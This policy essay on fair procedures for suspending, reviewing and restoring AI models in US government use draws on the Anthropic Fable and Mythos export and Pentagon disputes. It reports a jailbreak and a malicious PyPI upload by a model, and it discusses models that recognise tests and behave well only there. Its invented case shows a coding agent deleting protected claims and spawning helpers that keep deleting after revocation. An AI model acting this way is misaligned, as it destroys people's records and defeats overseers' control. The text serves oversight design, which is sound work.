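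techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The second trigger is reasonably clear, but the first could cover almost anything.

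The repair also only partly addressed the stated reason for the order. Lutnick had said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A better classifier makes Fable 5 harder for anyone to misuse, but it does not detect whether a user works for a foreign military intelligence service. The department did evaluate the risk of diversion before it let Mythos 5 return, and Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate.

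Anthropic could also have argued that the order was a mistake. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the jailbreak apparently gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic repaired the safeguards anyway, although the repair blocked harmless coding requests more often. A vendor losing sales every day may well accept a repair it considers unnecessary, so a quick settlement is weak evidence that the original decision was right.

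### From diagnosis to full access

For a model that lost access because of an incident, the steps toward return should come in this order:

1. **Identify the cause.** The investigators establish whether the fault lay in the weights, the instructions, the permissions or something else.
2. **Describe the repair.** Whoever made the change explains what it was, which versions and configurations it covers, and what side effects it has.
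3. **Rerun the incident.** Testers first confirm that the unrepaired system still fails, then run the repaired one under the same conditions.
4. **Test more widely.** An independent party changes the wording, tools and circumstances, and looks for related faults.
5. **Return access in stages.** The agency starts with limited access and states in advance what would suspend it again.

The order matters because each step makes the next easier to interpret. If nobody knows the cause, a clean rerun may mean only that the repair blocks one phrase. If the unrepaired system also passes the rerun, the rerun is missing whatever triggered the incident, so the repaired system's clean result is weak evidence that the repair works.

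Wider tests are necessary because fixing one fault may have no effect on another. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, did not target the behavior behind Mythos 5's malicious upload to PyPI.

The stages should limit what the model can do. Suppose the model sent a restricted file to an outside address. The agency could start by giving it copies of real tasks with the outgoing connection cut, then let it send files after a person approves each one, and finally let it send routine files without approval. In the early stages, the agency should count every attempt to send a restricted file, because the controls will stop the harm without correcting the behavior.

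In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a similar middle category, "approved with conditions". The conditions could include fuller logging, a human veto or earlier reassessment. The approval would cover the whole deployment, including its tools and intended use, and could lapse after a serious incident.

The agency should suspend a restored model again for minor errors only if they exceed the failure rate it accepted when it restored access. If the agency accepted that one task in 1,000 might go wrong, a single minor error in 5,000 tasks is better than it expected, and suspending the model for that error would contradict its earlier decision. For a serious failure, such as sending a secret file to an outsider, one attempt is enough reason to suspend access and investigate, but not to revoke access automatically.

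### How many clean trials?

No number of tests can prove that a model will never fail, but clean tests can put a limit on how often it is likely to fail. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance that all of them are clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

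(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. Hanley wanted doctors to stop treating an operation as safe just because nothing had gone wrong yet.

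| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials by the rule of three | Exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,956 |

The rule is less accurate for short tests. After 20 clean trials it gives 15 percent, while the exact bound in *Physical AI* (2026) is 13.9 percent.

The bound means that a model which fails once in 1,000 tasks would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 95 percent chance of being safe. A fairly good model can also fail the test, since one that fails once in 10,000 tasks has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

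If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would need about 4,700 trials with only one failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The agency should decide before testing starts whether to accept a longer test with one failure. Otherwise the vendor could keep testing until it happened to get a clean run of 3,000. If the vendor changes the weights after a failure, the count starts again.

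The acceptable failure rate depends on how many tasks the model will do and how much harm each failure could cause. At 50,000 tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 50 failures a day. That might be tolerable for badly formatted summaries, but not for leaked files.

Routine tests stop being useful for very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds in favor of the safer model.

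Targeted tests can give much stronger evidence than routine prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled tester would provoke the failure in 90 percent of attempts on an unsafe model and 10 percent of attempts on a safe one. One clean attempt is nine times as likely with the safe model, and gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean routine prompts that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the unsafe model. Rerunning the incident can have the same advantage, because it starts the model close to the point where it went wrong. When even targeted tests cannot rule out a catastrophe, the agency should limit the model's access so that a failure cannot cause one.

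### When clean trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model meets a failed login in 5 percent of its real tasks, and in a tenth of those it looks for a way around the restriction. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 200. If none of the 3,000 trials includes a failed login, the model can pass them all, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 will be too low by a factor of five. Running another 30,000 trials of the same kind would lower the bound further without changing the true rate.

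The trials must also be independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the model nearly always behaves the same way within a scenario, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10 percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting repeated runs as independent trials when reading AI developers' published results, one of which came from repeated attempts at a single task. It adds that a reported failure rate of 0 percent means little without the number of trials.

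Test results are also weaker evidence if the model can recognize tests. If it recognizes half of the trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,500 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound doubles to 2 in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, the results put no limit on its failure rate in real use. Adding different tests may not help, because the model could recognize those and behave well in them too.

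A staged return can reduce these problems because it supplies real tasks. The agency can count clean tasks at each stage toward the bound for the next one, as long as the conditions are similar. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents that manage computer networks, requires a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions to show a damage rate below 1 percent. An agency would likewise need a separate count for each type of access, because a thousand clean summaries would not show that a model can safely send email.

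Mukundan and colleagues recommend limiting the permitted use to what the evidence supports. If the tests covered only offline work, the agency could restore offline access and wait for better evidence about other uses. The vendor would regain some access, and the agency wouldn't have to overstate the test results.

### Does a successor inherit the revocation?

Vendors often replace a model within months, so a new version may be ready before the agency has finished reviewing the old one. The agency could extend the revocation to the new version, treat it like any other new model, or review it with special attention to the old one's fault.

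**The case for inheritance** is that new versions often share training data, methods and sometimes weights with their predecessors, so they may well have the same fault. Without inheritance, a vendor could also escape a revocation by renaming the model. Debarment law guards against a similar evasion. Under the FAR, officials can treat a company formed after a debarment as an affiliate of the debarred company if the two have the same or similar management, owners or principal employees. But officials must name the new company and let it respond before they extend the debarment to it.

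**The case for giving a new model a fresh start** is that the agency made its finding about different weights. If the new model inherited that finding, the agency could keep it out even after the vendor had fixed the fault, and vendors would have less reason to fix faults. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before deployment, so a model given a fresh start would still be checked.

A focused review has the advantage of using what the agency has learned without assuming that the fault is still there. The vendor explains what it changed, testers rerun the old incident, and the rest of the approval proceeds as usual. But rerunning the incident may not reveal the fault if it returns in a different form, so the testers also need to try variations.

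Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise shows why a focused review is usually the best choice. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, but still did so in about a third of runs. Automatically passing on the old model's restrictions would have taken no account of this large improvement, while an ordinary approval might have missed a fault that was still common. The review needs a deadline, because delay would also keep the restrictions in place.

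The other options suit some cases. If the vendor changes only the name, the revocation should carry over. If the weights stay the same and the safeguards change, whether it carries over depends on what caused it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a fault in the weights would affect both. A gap in Fable 5's classifier, however, would not be evidence against Mythos 5. There is a good case for giving a fresh start to a model that the vendor built separately, with different data and methods.

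None of this helps if the agency has excluded the vendor itself. A new version of the model does not resolve distrust of the company that made it, so the issue becomes whether the vendor is presently responsible.

### Safety conditions and policy conditions

A safety condition makes a failure less likely or less harmful. Examples are a repaired classifier, narrower permissions and a promise to report incidents. A policy condition requires the vendor to change what it permits customers to do, what it says in public or how it does business. An agency can usually tell them apart by asking whether compliance would make the model less likely to cause harm.

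The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" was mainly a policy condition. Dropping the two remaining restrictions from the contract would not have changed the model's weights. The Pentagon never identified a technical fault in Claude, so Anthropic has no repair to offer. The exclusion remains in force, and the most obvious thing Anthropic could change in response is its terms.

Supporters of such demands can argue that the military answers to elected officials and the courts, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations its software may assist. They can also argue that a usage restriction affects the product's reliability, because a commander may need it for a task its maker forbids. The vendor can decline and sell to somebody else. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, as Stanciuc (2026) reports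 in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Opponents can reply that the Pentagon could have protected all these interests by buying another model. An exclusion also restricts contractors and signals to other customers that the product is dangerous. If officials use exclusions to win negotiations, other agencies can no longer rely on security findings. Vendors may also drop limits that they consider necessary for safety. A demand that punishes criticism can also violate the First Amendment. Judge Lin called the parallel designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

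The opponents have the better argument about reinstatement. An agency can reasonably refuse to buy from a vendor that rejects its preferred contract terms, but the vendor should not have to accept those terms to remove a finding that its product is unsafe. If the agency is worried that a future model might refuse a military task without warning, it can set a safety condition that addresses that risk. The vendor could disclose any refusals it has trained into the model, and the agency could test the model on realistic missions before relying on it.

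Some conditions are harder to classify. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, which would help officials find jailbreaks before release. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and teams to work on "shared government priorities". The computing power and teams may be useful, but they have much less to do with the jailbreak that Amazon reported.

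Meeting the Commerce Department's conditions did not satisfy the Pentagon. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion in September, despite comments by Lutnick. By then Fable 5 had been back on general sale for two months.

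## What would a fair procedure look like in practice?

Even good rules on evidence and reinstatement leave open who applies them and how quickly. Researchers have proposed several ways to revoke an AI system's access, but they have worked out how to cut the system off in much more detail than what happens if somebody disputes the decision.

### What existing proposals leave open

Under the scheme Saparning proposed in January 2026, each deployment would have a digitally signed certificate that regulators and insurers could check automatically. The certificate could be suspended or revoked on four grounds: a serious incident, false or incomplete evidence, a change that takes the system beyond its approved scope, or new thresholds from the regulator. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end the authorization, and it would end automatically if a score fell below its minimum.

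Saparning describes no notice, right to answer, appeal or way to regain a certificate. These protections matter most for the automatic cutoff, because a wrong score could remove a model before any person had looked at it. Some scores are also unclear, so a vendor should be able to ask someone what they mean. For example, Saparning defines "Risk" as the probability and severity of harm but requires the score to be above a minimum, so presumably a high score means low risk.

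In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed putting the power to revoke an agent's authority into contracts that software can enforce. The triggers include a breach, an instruction from the person accountable for the agent, and unauthorized copying. The parties agree beforehand on any notice period and any time to fix the problem. If ending the agent's authority would cause significant loss, they can narrow it instead. This is more generous to the vendor than Saparning's scheme, but the paper's account of revocation does not explain who decides whether a disputed breach happened or how an agent regains its authority.

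Pistillo and colleagues do not name a reviewer, set a deadline or choose a standard of proof for the "formal review" they recommend.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for external auditors, but none of its five dated commitments gives them a role in removing a model from an agency or hearing an appeal. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, which the companies signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

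The auditors' reports will go to the companies' own boards, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). These reports could be useful evidence about a vendor's controls if the vendor shared them, but an auditor hired by the vendor should not decide a dispute between the vendor and an agency. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The White House task force that agreed the dates would not be a neutral judge in Anthropic's case either, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's assessment of the company.

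### An invented case: the first day

The following case is invented. A federal agency that pays disability benefits has hired a contractor to maintain its claims software. The contractor, which is the deployer, uses a coding agent built on a vendor's model. One Tuesday the contractor asks the agent to remove duplicate entries from a database but leave the closed claims alone. At 9:00 a.m. the agent starts deleting closed claims, which people need to appeal the loss of their benefits. By the time an alarm goes off at 9:12, the agent has deleted 12,000 of them.

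At 9:20 the agency's duty officer cancels the agent's permission to change data. The agent has created two helper agents with their own credentials, and one of them keeps deleting data until 9:31. Blycha and colleagues would avoid this by making every helper's credentials depend on the original agent's. They would also record when the authority ended and when the activity stopped, so the officer logs both times. The agent can order computing time from an outside supplier, so the officer warns the supplier too. Under common law, an organization can remain bound by agreements its agent makes with someone who does not know the agent's authority has ended.

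The same model version also runs a help-desk tool that can only read documents. The officer leaves the tool running but removes delete permission from every other agent at the agency that uses the version. The tool cannot delete anything, so turning it off would not prevent this harm, although there is a good argument for switching the version off completely because the cause could lie in the weights.

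The officer should have to try the narrower restriction first whenever it would stop the harm just as quickly. If the agent is getting around its limits, or the officer cannot tell which systems the agent can reach, the officer should start with a broader suspension and narrow it later.

By 1 p.m. the agency has copied the damaged database, the transcript and the contractor's settings, and the vendor has promised to keep the weights and its own logs. The agency's records office, which had no part in the project, stores a sealed copy. It also calculates a digital fingerprint for each file, as Saparning proposes for the evidence behind a certificate. If anyone changes a file afterward, its fingerprint will no longer match. A fingerprint cannot reveal an earlier change, so the office collects the contractor's and the vendor's logs separately.

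The contractor restores the claims from a backup only after that. It would have preferred to restore them first, and that would have been right if anyone's payment that day had depended on them, but in this case waiting only delays the restoration by four hours.

At 5 p.m. the agency sends written notice to the vendor, the contractor and the offices that rely on the agent. The notice identifies the model version, the instructions, the deletions and the permissions the agency has suspended. It also names the person who will decide and gives the date answers are due. The agency sends the notice before it knows the cause because the vendor may be able to help find it. Waiting would have made the notice more accurate, but the notice can state that the cause is unknown.

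The agency keeps the notice confidential for now. It warns other agencies that use the same version, and it tells the affected claimants what happened to their records without naming the vendor. The vendor may also report the incident to the White House. The task force told AI companies in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The agency should not treat such a report as an admission of fault, because doing so would give vendors a reason to report less.

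### The first month

By Friday, an official outside the security team checks whether the suspension is still justified and whether it could be narrower. An obvious mistake might last for weeks if the agency left this check until the investigation ended, though waiting could save work. In this case, the official restores delete access to one agent that works only on disposable test data.

Staff from the agency's inspector general investigate, with engineers on loan from another agency, and report what happened and why. A senior official who neither chose the model nor manages the project then writes the decision. This official should not be the chief information officer, whose office approved the agent's permissions and so has a reason to blame the model, even though the chief information officer knows the systems and could probably decide sooner. A small agency with nobody suitable could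 borrow an official from a larger one.

The vendor and the contractor have ten working days to answer in writing, and either company can ask for more time. Allowing 30 days, as contractors get in debarment cases, would leave more time for testing but prolong the suspension.

The contractor answers that the model ignored a clear instruction. The vendor answers that the model no longer had the instruction, because the contractor's software left it out when condensing the earlier conversation. Since each company blames the other, each sees the other's answer and gets three more working days to reply. The official would hold a hearing if the result depended on someone's memory, but the transcript confirms that the instruction was missing.

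The investigators then restart the agent 40 times from just before the deletion. With the original summary, it deletes closed claims in 34 runs. With the instruction restored, it still deletes them in 6. The vendor is therefore mostly right about the cause, but the model seems to have contributed.

In the fourth week, the official orders the contractor to fix its software and to remove the agent's access to live data that the task did not require. The agent can write code again, but this model version may not delete live records at the agency unless a person approves each deletion. The official chooses this restriction because the evidence is only about deletion, and human approval deals with that, although revoking all access would be easier to enforce and might prevent related faults. In a written decision, the official explains which evidence they accepted, why a narrower or wider restriction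 would be worse, and what the vendor must show to have the restriction lifted.

A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when somebody misses it. The agency's rules therefore attach a consequence to each one:

| Step | Time limit | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| First check of the suspension | 3 working days | The agency head must decide the same day |
| Written answers | 10 working days | The official decides on the other evidence |
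| Decision | 30 days, plus one extension of up to 30 | Access returns, with a person approving each risky action |
| Filing an appeal | 15 days after the decision | The decision becomes final |
| Deciding an appeal | 30 days | The appeal body publishes its reasons for the delay and a new date |
| Testing a repaired version | 30 days after the vendor's request | The appeal body can order an independent test |

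To extend a suspension, the official must identify the test or document that is still missing. After 60 days, the agent returns under supervision because the agency may still not know whether it is safe. Many security officials would prefer no final limit for the same reason, and their concern is reasonable. For the few kinds of access that no human check could make safe, the agency head could extend the suspension a month at a time, and the vendor could appeal each extension.

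### The appeal and the return

The vendor appeals 12 days after the decision. It argues that the six deletions happened because the investigators' simulated database wrongly described the closed claims as a spare copy. A panel of three people from outside the agency hears the appeal: a lawyer, an engineer and somebody who has run a benefits system. The panel hears cases from many agencies, so its members gain experience that no single agency could provide. The restriction stays in force during the appeal, though the panel can lift it early if the vendor seems likely to win.

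They order 100 new reruns on an accurate copy of the database, and the agent deletes closed claims in three of them. The vendor was right about the simulation, but a failure rate of around 3 percent is still too high for unsupervised work on live records. The appeal body corrects the finding and keeps the restriction.

The appeal body could instead have asked only whether the official's decision was reasonable, as the DOHA Appeal Board does in clearance cases. That would have been faster and cheaper, but it would probably have left a failure rate of 15 percent on the record, and other agencies might have relied on it. The appeal body also has less reason to defer on facts that anyone with the right equipment can retest. It should give the agency more latitude in deciding how much risk the agency's work can tolerate, since the agency must answer to the claimants. The vendor can still go to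 court afterward if the law gives it a claim.

In the fifteenth week, the vendor offers a new version. The agency chooses a focused review over the full approval process for a new model, although the full process might reveal unrelated faults. An independent tester finds no wrongful deletions in 3,000 varied trials. The agent then deletes live records with a person's approval for four weeks, and without approval after that.

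### Keeping decisions consistent

Another agency could follow all these steps and still treat the same fault more harshly. Clearance cases suggest that nobody would notice unless agencies published their reasons. Each published decision should describe the model version, its setup, what it did, the cause and the result. The agency can leave out personal data, and can hold back details that would help an attacker until the vendor has fixed the fault.

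Before deciding, an official should look for earlier cases that involved a similar action and similar access, and explain any difference in the result. For example, another agency might have revoked all access after a similar deletion because its agent had also hidden what it did. Earlier decisions should not be binding yet, because there would be few of them at first, some would be wrong, and the models would keep changing.

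Agencies should also have a second official decide a random tenth of cases from the same file, without seeing the first result. If the two officials disagree, the case should go straight to the appeal body. Using the second decision only as a statistic would be cheaper, but it could leave a vendor under a restriction that an equally qualified official would have rejected.

Officials can agree often by chance. If two officials each restrict access in 80 percent of cases, they will agree 68 percent of the time even if their decisions are unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agreement rate of 80 percent would be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Small samples are also unreliable. Four disagreements in 20 cases would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent, so agencies would have to pool their results.

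Each agency should report how many suspensions it imposed, how many ended without a decision, and how many decisions the appeal body reversed. Cases decided twice, by different officials, would help explain a low reversal rate. If the officials often disagree but the appeal body hardly ever reverses them, the appeal body is probably too deferential.

### Objections to having a procedure

A fair procedure need not delay urgent action. In the invented case, the duty officer needed nobody's permission to stop the agent, and the first notice went out almost eight hours later. Officials have more reason to worry about delay when an agency has to create the procedure. Mark and Scher explain that for a significant federal regulation, review by the White House budget office can take 90 days before the agency publishes its proposal. The public then gets 30 to 180 days to comment, and a final review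 can take another 90 days.

Even a standard questionnaire can take months to approve. An agency generally needs the budget office's approval to put identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list, including the budget office's own review, add up to 268. An agency should therefore write its procedure and get its forms approved before it has an incident.

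An agency may also be able to avoid some of the delay by skipping public comment. Rules about agency management or contracts do not require it, and an agency can skip it for other rules if it has "good cause". The federal appeals court in Washington accepted the good-cause exception for 2003 rules on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons, even though officials issued the rules well after the September 11 attacks. But skipping public comment on a rule is different from refusing to hear the company that the rule affects.

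Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a detailed notice about a model on a classified network could reveal what the network is for. The agency could show the full file to a vendor employee with the right clearance. If the vendor has no such employee, the agency could appoint a cleared engineer to challenge the evidence on the vendor's behalf without revealing it to the vendor. The engineer may not know the model well, so this is worse than letting the vendor answer for itself, but it is better than leaving the evidence unchallenged. Vendors have secrets too, so the contractor might get only a summary of how the vendor trained the model.

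A vendor gains little from delay while the restriction remains in force, but it might withhold documents until the 60 days run out. Delays that the vendor requests or causes should therefore not count toward the limit. The agency's own delays should count, because it has a reason to delay once it has bought a replacement.

The government is entitled to choose its tools, so the full procedure should apply only when an agency removes a model early because of an alleged fault, or when it records a finding that other agencies may rely on. A log entry is enough when an administrator cancels an access key for a day.

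Agencies might then describe every removal as a simple preference. To discourage this, the rules could bar an agency that skips the procedure from telling other agencies or contractors that the model is unsafe, except in a short emergency warning. The agency could still stop using the model, but it could not damage the vendor's other business with an accusation the vendor had no chance to answer. Some agencies would probably accept this restriction to avoid the work of the procedure, and their reports should show how often they do.
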